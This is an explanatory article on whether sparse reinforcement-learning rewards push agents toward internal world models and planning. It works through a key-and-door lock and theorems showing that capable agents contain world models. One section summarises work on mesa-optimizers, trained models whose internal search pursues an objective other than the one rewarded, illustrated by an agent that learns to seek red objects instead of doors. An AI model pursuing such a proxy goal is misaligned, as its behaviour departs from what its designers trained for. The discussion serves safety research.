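# Whether sparse rewards select for internal world models and planning

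## Rare reward, world models and planning: the terms and the dispute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. Some tasks give reward at nearly every step, such as a racing game that counts distance covered. Others give it only when something rare happens, such as a proof passing verification or a robot finishing an assembly. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse, and they disagree about how it affects the program that learns from it. Sparse reward might favour programs that model their surroundings and use the model to plan, but it might also leave a program with nothing to learn from. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because a trained program that searches for good actions may judge them by a different standard from the one its designers rewarded.

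### A room with a key and a door

In a simple example, a program acts in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each move, the agent has four possible actions. It must make twenty correct moves in a row to fetch the key and open the door, and any wrong move ends the attempt. It receives a reward of 1 for opening the door and no reward for anything else, including fetching the key.

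The agent's *policy* is its rule of behaviour: for every state of the room, a probability for each of the four actions. To compare policies one needs a measure of how an attempt went. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual one, the *return* from time $t$:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

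Here $R$ is the reward for action $A_k$ in state $S_k$, and $T$ is the end of the attempt. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return at the start of twenty correct moves is $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 0.14. A *value function* gives the average return of a policy from a given state onward, and an action value $q(s,a)$ gives the average return after action $a$ in state $s$.

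A common learning method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each action value by an error term:

$$\delta = R(s,a) + \gamma\, q(s',a') - q(s,a)$$

This is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the next state and action, minus the old estimate. Suppose all values in the room start at zero. Then $\delta$ is zero at every move until the door first opens, and a policy that acts at random opens it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts ($4^{20}$). Until then no value changes, so nothing changes the policy either. A task in which random action almost never reaches the first reward is called a *hard-exploration task*.

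### Rare is not the same as late

A *sparse reward* is zero except when a rare event occurs. A *delayed reward* arrives long after the actions that caused it, whether or not it is rare. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse the two, which is easy to do in cases like the room, where the reward is both sparse and delayed.

Two variations on the room separate the rarity of a reward from its delay. In the first, a keypad replaces the twenty moves, and one code in a trillion opens the door at once, so the reward is extremely rare but immediate. In the second, a right turn on the first move earns the reward and a left turn forfeits it, so half of all random attempts succeed. The reward arrives only after a thousand idle moves, however, and the whole difficulty is finding out that it depended only on the first move.

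The keypad poses an *exploration* problem because the agent has to find the reward at least once. With the long wait, the agent has to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward, which is called *credit assignment*. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most credit-assignment methods use recency as a proxy for cause, so they strengthen the moves closest to the reward even when those moves did nothing to produce it. The terms are still used loosely. For example, *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn with limited guidance from a language model, defines sparse and delayed reward separately but then ties both to credit assignment.

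Pignatelli and colleagues use their own example of a key and a door to separate exploration from credit assignment. Opening the door for the first time, by luck, belongs to exploration. Credit assignment begins once that episode is in the agent's store of experience. It is a fundamental open question, they write, how many such episodes the store must hold before a method starts to converge on the best policy. A first success is necessary but may be far from enough, because standard algorithms often fail to extract a reliable signal from a few isolated successes. They do much better when training replays those successes more often.

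Rarity also has a formal measure, which comes from Arumugam and colleagues (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. As Pignatelli and colleagues write it, a task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big( P(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, P(Z \mid s) \big) \right] \le \varepsilon$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here the distribution of returns given the state and action from the distribution given the state alone. Under a random policy in the room, both distributions put almost all their probability on zero, so the divergence is nearly zero. Under a policy that already gets nearly every move right, a single mistake turns a probable reward into a certain zero, so each action gives substantial information about the return. The result therefore depends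 on which policies the set $\Pi$ contains, and whether reward is rare depends on both the task and the policy.

### What designers can add

Designers seldom train an agent on a reward this rare alone. *Reward shaping* adds reward for progress toward the real goal, such as 0.1 for picking up the key. However, an agent that can drop the key and pick it up again may repeat this indefinitely and never open the door. An *exploration bonus*, also called intrinsic motivation, is reward for novelty or surprise, such as visiting a corner of the room that the agent has rarely entered. An *auxiliary loss* is a training objective added to the reward objective; a typical one is to predict the next camera image. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as input ("reach the key", "reach the door") and acts to reach it, so one network can practise many goals besides the rewarded one.

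A *model-based* agent has a component designed to predict the environment, while a *model-free* agent trains without one. These labels describe the agent's design, not what its network learns during training. An agent without such a component has an *implicit world model* if an observer can recover predictions about the environment from its policy or values.

### Three things called a world model, two places for planning

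In the weakest usage, a world model is a *state map*, a record of the world's current state. A state map of the room would encode where the agent stands and whether it holds the key. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for this usage. A simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. If an equally simple function could read it from the raw input, the network has learned nothing and the criteria are not met. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work.

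A *transition model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, it might predict that stepping left from a particular square leads to the key.

A *reward-and-value model* predicts less about the room, covering only what matters for choosing moves. It outputs 0.83 for one sequence of moves and 0 for another, and its internal codes need not correspond to squares, keys or walls. TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of such learned codes to compute its action values, comes close to this type.

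These differences affect what an experiment can establish. A state map alone cannot support planning because it contains no information about what an action would change, so the unqualified term *world model* is best reserved for information that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Good behaviour is weak evidence for any of the three. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

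Planning needs a similar division. *Decision-time planning* means predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives just before acting, as a chess program does. *Planning in training* uses search or imagined experience to improve a policy, which may then act without either. For example, an agent with a transition model of the room could run a million imagined attempts during training and afterwards walk to the key without predicting the consequences of its actions.

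### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies the vocabulary for search that training itself produces. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Because the criterion concerns internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but the search was done by its human designer.

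The *base optimizer* is the training process that adjusts a model's parameters, usually some form of gradient descent. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that is itself an optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*). Its *mesa-objective*, the objective it searches by, is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red objects scores just as well in those mazes. If the doors are blue and other objects are red, it may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

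A chess program with hand-written tree search is an optimizer, but it is not evidence that training produces search on its own. An agent that walks to the key by reflex is not an optimizer, however well it performs. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that the limited interpretability of neural networks makes it hard to check whether a given model is one.

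### The argument that sparse reward favours search

The case runs in four steps.

1. Where reward is sparse, only long correct sequences of actions earn it.
2. Fixed reactions rarely produce such sequences in situations the agent has not met before.
3. Search with a model of the environment can produce them, because it works out a fresh sequence for each situation.
4. Training strengthens whatever preceded reward, and so it strengthens search.

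The steps in the middle draw on reasoning that Hubinger and colleagues did supply, though sparse reward is not among the conditions they list for mesa-optimization. Their main condition is diversity. In a toy model they suppose $N$ versions of the environment, each of which demands a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It spends $f(x)$ of them on finding a learned algorithm that can apply $x$ bits of search of its own, and spreads the remainder over the $N$ versions. The best $x$ is

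$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f$ is smooth and grows ever steeper, the optimum lies where $f'(x) = N$, so more internal search is worthwhile until the next bit of it takes $N$ bits to find. With one fixed room, $N$ is 1 and search is of little use. The agent can memorise twenty four-way choices in 40 bits, far fewer than a path-finding program takes. If the key, door and walls move at every attempt, $N$ is enormous and the memorised list is useless. Step 2 therefore holds only for varied tasks, and a task can be varied or monotonous whether its reward is dense or sparse. Hubinger and colleagues allow one exception. In a single maze that is long enough, strong pressure toward short programs could still favour a general path-finder over a list of turns.

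The formula has no term for how rare reward is, so rarity enters through $P$, if at all. Hubinger and colleagues take $P$ to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, but a step at which every policy scores zero does not narrow the candidates. Since $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$, a shortage of reward would then limit the amount of search that training can find. In this extension of the toy model, which Hubinger and colleagues do not make, sparse reward works against mesa-optimization.

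The same difficulty is easier to see in step 4, which assumes some successes. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm *reachable* if a path of nearly steady improvement leads to it. They add that a search algorithm may bring no gain until a large part of it is in place. In the room, for example, a half-built planner earns the same reward as random action.

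A defender of the argument can reply by comparing sparse reward with dense reward. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for every step toward the key. The best policy stays the same, but a reflex that heads for the key and never manages the door now receives regular reward, and training may settle there. Door-only reward gives that reflex nothing, so it is a stricter filter, and planners could well be over-represented among the policies that pass it. But the same filter also excludes a planner that is still developing and can't yet open the door. Which effect matters more is an empirical question.

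### Three rival claims

The claim that sparse reward selects for planning is therefore most plausible for tasks that vary, and for the stage of training after the agent's first successes. It predicts that, among agents that master the same task, those trained on the final reward alone should contain more internal search than those trained with reward shaping. A variant of the claim is that training gives the agent an internal reward for progress, either alongside a planner or in place of one.

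The opposing view is that sparse reward stops learning. Arumugam and colleagues describe a large grid in which only reaching the goal gives a reward. A random policy would probably get a return of zero for every state and action it visits, so learning would have no basis for selecting a planner over a reflexive policy, or either over random behaviour. People who hold this view can accept that planning would help, but they deny that sparse reward can produce it from scratch.

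The remaining claim is that success on sparse tasks comes from the shaping, bonuses, auxiliary losses or built-in search that designers add. Built-in search may even reduce the pressure to learn search. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) gives the claim some support. It describes a network that prunes the graph a robot uses to explore, where success is measured mainly by how much of the environment the robot has covered by the end. The developers added small intermediate rewards for the knowledge gained from each pruning decision. They report that these rewards did not fully solve the problem but were critical for learning a value function. This is one team's experience, with a reward that was late more than rare, and it leaves open whether the final reward alone would have worked with far more training.

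The three claims can each be true of different tasks, or of different stages of one training run. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to hold the task and architecture fixed, change only the reward or only the addition, and examine the successful agents' internals as well as their scores.

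## Calculations of what a rare reward can teach

The room with the key and the locked door is simple enough to show exactly how much training can get from a rare reward, before and after the first success. Theorists call a task like this a *combination lock*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which each state offers a good action, which moves the agent along a chain, and a bad one, which ends the attempt. Only the last good action earns a reward. If the chain takes $H$ good actions, an agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts. For the room, with its four actions and twenty moves, the average is the $4^{20}$ attempts given earlier, about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand attempts per second would need about 35 years, and ten more moves would multiply that time by about a million.

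### Before the door first opens

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly instead of storing action values, but before the first success they stall just as temporal-difference learning does. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the standard formula:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a) \big]$$

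The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as a network's weights. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change in those numbers that would make action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and the action value $Q$ sets the size of the change. The averages cover the states the current policy visits and the actions it takes there. Since $Q$ is unknown, the simplest methods use the return the agent received. In a failed attempt every return is zero, so every term is zero, whatever the network computed before it acted.

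Training therefore changes neither a planner nor a network that moves at random while both keep failing. Planning gains an advantage only once it produces successes. A planner that gets the first fifteen moves right and guesses the last five opens the door once in 1,024 attempts on average, so training would soon strengthen it. One that gets only the first five right and guesses the rest succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

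Many practical methods subtract a predicted return from the actual one. This produces updates while the prediction is still wrong, but those updates contain no information about the door. The same problem arises when language-model training compares a group of answers and all of them fail.

The exact gradient isn't zero, because a random policy has a tiny chance of success. That chance is a product of twenty probabilities, so its derivative with respect to any one of them is $(1/4)^{19}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{-12}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves more generally that, in long four-action chains, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ if the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. Several higher derivatives are just as small. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly perfect or that it almost never reaches the reward.

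### After the first success

Suppose the agent opens the door once by luck. Its policy holds four scores for each state, one per action and all equal at first, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Without discounting, one update of step size 1 raises the probability of each right move from 0.25 to about 0.475, and the chance of opening the door rises from one in 1.1 trillion to about one in 2.9 million. With a step size of 0.1, each probability reaches only 0.269, and the chance is still about one in 250 billion. Ten such updates on the same stored attempt would raise it to about one in 10 million. Replaying rare successes therefore helps, as Pignatelli and colleagues noted.

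These updates raise twenty probabilities in twenty states, but they don't teach the agent where any move leads. The finished policy amounts to the 40-bit list of moves described earlier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, make the same point about deterministic environments in general, that an agent can simply learn a sequence of actions. So if the lock never changes, even an extremely rare reward does not select for a world model.

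If the layout changes between attempts, separate lists for $N$ layouts take $40N$ bits. A general procedure takes a fixed number of bits, $c$, so it is shorter once $N$ exceeds $c/40$. If $c$ were 4,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, the procedure would be shorter for more than 100 layouts.

All this assumes the agent can see the relevant clues. If the correct moves are hidden and never repeat, no policy has a better than one in 1.1 trillion chance of success, with or without a model. Even with visible clues, the general procedure may not need planning. If arrows on the floor show each next move, the agent only needs a four-entry table that matches each arrow to a move. Search becomes useful when the agent sees only walls, a key and a door, and must combine them into a route. The reward is equally rare in all these rooms, so its rarity can't be what makes search useful. Rarity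 does affect how soon training can discover a general procedure. A single success reinforces a memorised list of moves just as well, so the agent needs successes on several layouts before training can favour the general procedure.

### Exploring on purpose, with or without a model

The figure of 1.1 trillion attempts applies to an agent that explores at random. An agent that remembers which moves have failed in each state, and avoids them, needs at most 61. Each of the twenty states has three wrong moves, so the agent can fail at most 60 times before it succeeds. This works because a wrong move ends the attempt at once, so the agent knows that its last move was the wrong one.

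Algorithms with mathematical guarantees extend this idea to environments that involve chance. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, E3 adds the state to a partial model of the environment, in which one extra state represents all the states still unknown. It then uses the model to compute one plan that maximizes return and another that maximizes the chance of leaving the known states. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan is nearly optimal or the second has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state. The number of actions E3 needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that matter.

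The agent in *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. In its model, every untried action initially leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model, which takes it either to real reward or to an action whose assumed reward turns out to be false. With high probability, it gets close to the best achievable average reward in a polynomial number of steps. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, R-MAX needs at most $S \times A \times H$ moves in a deterministic environment, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For the room, that is 1,600 moves.

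Both algorithms build a world model and plan with it, but Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, obtained a comparable guarantee without one. Their algorithm stores a value for each action in each state at each step $h$, and a count $t$ of how often the agent has tried it. Every value starts at $H$, the most that an attempt could possibly earn. After each move, the algorithm makes the update

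$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_t\big[\, r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t \,\big]$$

where $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest current value in the next state, capped at $H$, and $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ sets how far the old value moves. The bonus $b_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. An action that it has seldom tried keeps a high value, and the update passes this optimism back to earlier states, so the agent travels toward unfamiliar parts of the environment without predicting what it will find there.

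Jin and colleagues measure efficiency by *regret*, the total reward lost relative to the best policy. After $T$ moves, the better of their two model-free versions has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, ignoring logarithms and terms that matter only early on. The best model-based algorithms in their comparison achieve $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which is also a lower limit for any algorithm. When $H=20$, the model-free regret is about 4.5 times larger. However, the model-free algorithm stores only about 1,600 values for the room, while a full transition model needs 32,000. If the same learner started with values of zero and explored only through occasional random moves, it would need exponentially many attempts.

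These guarantees are loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the simpler version guarantees the agent some reward in the room only after about 256 million attempts, which is far fewer than 1.1 trillion but far more than the 61 that methodical elimination needs. The result still shows that directed exploration does not require a component that predicts the environment, but because the designers wrote the optimism into the algorithm, it doesn't show that sparse reward produces directed exploration.

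*PC-PG* (2020) adds directed exploration to a policy-gradient method and tests the result on a harder lock with ten actions. The new method solved the lock at every length tested. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, succeeded only when the lock was two moves long. However, each correct move in this lock carried a small penalty, so PPO's failures don't isolate the effect of rare reward.

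Models can still be essential for learning quickly in large environments. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, study environments whose state consists of many variables, each influenced by only a few others. For example, a building with thirty light switches has over a billion states, but an agent could learn what each switch does separately. In a family of such environments, a model-based algorithm needs a number of attempts polynomial in $H$, while model-free algorithms need exponentially many in the worst case. The proof assumes that the model-based learner starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, and that the model-free learner sees each state only through a set of value functions or policies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of these functions or policies could remove the gap. The result shows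 that world models are valuable to a learner whose designer knows how the environment is structured, but not whether reward alone would lead a network to form one.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is a deterministic task where it needs roughly $A^H/2$ attempts to have an even chance of finding the best policy. A version of the room would be such a task if wrong moves did not end the attempt and every sequence of moves led to a different state. A planner could not do better there, because nothing it observed would help it predict which sequence opened the door.

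### Value as distance to the goal

Once an agent has found the reward, a value function can do much of the work that search would otherwise do. In a deterministic environment with a single final reward of 1, let $d(s)$ be the smallest number of moves the agent must make from state $s$ before the rewarded move. The best achievable value satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[ R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \big]$$

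If the rewarded move is available now, the value is 1. One move earlier there is no immediate reward and the best next state is worth 1, so the value is $\gamma$. One move before that it is $\gamma^2$, and in general

$$V^*(s) = \gamma^{d(s)}$$

From the start of the room, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$, as calculated earlier. The agent can follow a shortest path by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value, but this requires knowing where each move leads. If it has learned action values, it can pick the largest of four numbers without predicting where any move leads.

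The search has already happened during training. With one-step temporal-difference learning, the first success changes only the value of the last move. The second success changes the value of the move before it, and the twentieth reaches the start. If the agent takes the highest-valued move where it has one and guesses elsewhere, the expected total is

$$4^{20} + 4^{19} + \dots + 4 \approx 1.47 \text{ trillion}$$

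attempts, three quarters of them before the first success. Updating a stored success from its last move to its first would carry the value all the way back at once.

Learned values have limits as a replacement for search. When the discount is steep, they become unreliable far from the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state a hundred moves away has a value of about 0.00003, and small errors can hide the difference between its neighbours. A table of values also applies to only one goal in one layout. If the door moves, an agent with a transition model can use the model to compute new values, while an agent with only a table has to learn them again. A network could take the layout as an input and output correct values for rooms that weren't in its training data. It would have to work out distances internally, perhaps through something like search, so good values don't by themselves show that a network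 isn't planning.

### Partial signals and generalisation

A room with no reward before the door is an extreme case. If picking up the key after ten moves also earned a reward, the task would split into two ten-move tasks. Random moves would solve each about once in a million attempts. Many real tasks provide such partial signals without a designer adding them.

Laidlaw and colleagues examined how common such help is by computing complete tables of states and rewards for 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks. For each task, they calculated the action values of a policy that acts at random. In 104 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest of these values was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Agents can therefore do well on many benchmarks without looking far ahead, so high scores on them are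 weak evidence of planning.

The lock passes this test. From its start, the right move leads to the reward once in $4^{19}$ random continuations and the wrong moves never do, so the right move has the highest value. But an agent would need hundreds of billions of attempts to detect the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the *effective horizon*, which combines how many steps an algorithm must search ahead with how many random continuations it must sample. In most of the 155 cases, the effective horizon is far shorter than the full length of the task. The lock still resembles some real tasks. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares a similar chain with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious for difficult exploration, and finds that the two produce similar returns at the start of training.

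The calculations also treat every state separately, whereas neural networks generalise between states. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) distinguishes two versions of the chain for this reason. In the ordered version the correct action is the same in every state, and in the randomised version it varies. Only the randomised version has the full exponential difficulty for a neural network. This is probably because an untrained network tends to prefer the same action in similar states, so it may walk the whole ordered chain by accident. The network's initial tendencies, as well as the task, can therefore affect which behaviour first earns a rare reward and so gets strengthened by training.

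## Theorems on which tasks force an agent to hold a world model

An agent can learn to open a lock that never changes without learning what most of its possible moves do. Some theorists have therefore asked which tasks an agent can do well only if it has learned how its environment responds to actions. The central result comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The proof doesn't involve reward, so connecting the result to sparse rewards requires a separate argument.

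### The Good Regulator Theorem

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the Good Regulator Theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes much less than its title states. It shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then treat the policy itself as the model.

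Such a policy can be trivial. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees whenever its heater is off, a thermostat stuck at "off" regulates it perfectly, but nobody could learn how the heater affects the cellar by studying the thermostat. A more useful theorem has to define a world model as something that predicts and set tasks that a constant policy fails.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, with errors below some bound. Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

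The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the *depth*, $n$. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. Which option is better depends on how likely each operation is to work, so we can infer something about those probabilities from the choices of a robot that chooses well.

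The theorem allows for imperfect agents through a failure rate $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For every goal $g$ of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } g) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible policy achieves } g)$$

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

### How a first move reveals a probability

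Suppose the lock in the room is stiff, turning the key works with probability 0.3, and the agent can always come back and try again. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left and then have the key work at most $k$ times in the next 25 tries, or step right and then have the key work more than $k$ times in those tries. The step doesn't affect the lock, so the agent's choice of direction is a bet on whether the key will work more than $k$ times.

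For $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.34, so a good agent steps right. For $k = 8$, the chance of at most eight is 0.68, so it steps left. For $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.51, so the bet is almost even. An optimal agent therefore switches from right to left at 7, and the observer estimates the probability as 7/25, or 0.28. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent may take either side of the bet at $k = 7$, so the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32. The observer needs only the agent's first step for each value of $k$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

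In general, let $X$ be the number of successes in $m$ tries and $k^*$ the switching point. The failure rate guarantees that $X \le k^*$ and $X \ge k^*$ each have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which is 0.47 when $\delta = 0.1$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from an average. Here it places $k^*$ within $\sqrt{mP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of the average number of successes, $mP$, and dividing by $m$ gives the error of the estimate. The first step takes one sub-goal and each try takes two, one for turning the key and one for the result, so $n = 2m+1$ and

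$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is widest at $P = 0.5$, where $\delta = 0.1$ gives about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 tries) and 0.053 at depth 201 (100 tries). Even for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, the bound is about 0.105 if the agent keeps to that failure rate up to depth 451.

Relative to the probability being estimated, the guarantee is weakest for unlikely transitions. If the key works once in a hundred turns, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.021, more than twice the probability. An agent could treat the key as useless and still place every 25-try bet correctly. So when a reward is rare because it depends on an unlikely event, the theorem guarantees least about the transition that produces the reward. For transitions that always or never happen, $P(1-P)$ is zero, so the observer recovers the probability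 exactly.

### Goals that end at the next step

At depth 1 the bound gives no information about the transition probabilities, and a second theorem shows that no better proof could change this. Suppose an agent only has to bring about some state at the next step. To do this perfectly, it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues point out that its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions had the same effects. In that environment the probability of any transition could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent's policy puts no limit on it.

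### A trial on agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. At depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though the agents failed some goals completely, which put them outside the theorem's guarantee.

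However, each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour. It does not show whether an agent trained without a predictive component would acquire a model.

### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, while many trained policies choose actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to such policies, provided $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that chooses its first step by tossing a fair coin, then pursues the corresponding alternative, achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, yet its coin tosses reveal nothing about the environment.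 Randomness also loosens the bound. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.19 for 25 tries and 0.08 for 100.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal about 25 tries combines $2^{25}$ (more than 33 million) possible orders of success and failure, while the simpler goals combine only two. For example, the agent can step left and have the key work three times in a row, or step right and have it fail ten times in a row. If an optimal agent steps right, then $(1-P)^{10}$ is at least $P^3$, so $P$ is at most about 0.30. For deterministic agents, the error from such goals shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

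Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states, proving that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. The goals demand little navigation, since an agent can wander at random until it happens to try the key, and only its first step requires knowledge of the odds. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which all states look alike could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slowness might make the theorem false.

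Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the demand that the agent do well on every goal. *Regret* here is the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best success rate, and it only has to be low on average over the test goals. With $m$ tries per goal and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{m\,(1-2\gamma)}} \;+\; \frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\,\bar\delta$$

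plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$. The number $\gamma$, which can take any value between 0 and 1/2, separates nearly even bets from lopsided ones. Regret says little about the nearly even bets, because they cost almost nothing to get wrong. With $\gamma = 0.25$, an average regret of 0.05 contributes 0.075 to the bound however many tries the goals involve. In the original bound, greater depth could make up for any failure rate below 1, but here it cannot.

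For hidden states, Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe after a prescribed series of actions. Suppose the agent sees the same closed door in two episodes but picked up the key in only one of them. The door will open with probability 0.8 in that episode and 0.2 in the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two episodes must bet the same way in both, so its average success rate is 37.5% below the best achievable. An agent with low regret must therefore remember the difference. But a simple bet reveals only which outcome is more likely, since the right bet is the same whether the door opens with probability 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and a series of lotteries with known odds.

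The tests must also include, for each answer, cases where that answer is clearly right. Otherwise an agent could pass by always giving the same answer, as the stuck thermostat does. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must keep distinctions its goals never test. Khetarpal and colleagues and Harwood and colleagues published further extensions in 2026. Nayebi groups these with work on recovering explicit models in fully observed environments.

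### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that it is unrealistic to assume a single failure rate for all goals. Suppose an agent reaches only 90% of the best possible success rate on some goal. A longer goal can require the agent to achieve that goal many times, returning to the start each time. After seven rounds the agent falls below half of the best possible rate, and after 22 rounds below a tenth. An imperfect agent therefore exceeds any fixed failure rate once the goal is long enough.

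The proof covers deterministic agents that consider only the current state and the goal, a narrower class than the original theorem allows. The original bound still holds at any depth where the agent meets the assumed failure rate. But these agents cannot keep their failure rate steady over all goals as depth grows, which undercuts a remark by Richens and colleagues that even a highly fallible agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals.

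Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time instead. Their either-or goals ask for exactly $r$ successes or exactly $r+1$. For a certified transition, with $\delta$ below one half and $m$ tries, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.055 for 25 tries, about half the original bound. But the second term does not shrink with more tries, so the original bound is tighter beyond roughly 240 tries. The procedure also needs the true probability, so it is better suited to an audit in a simulator than to the study of an unknown environment.

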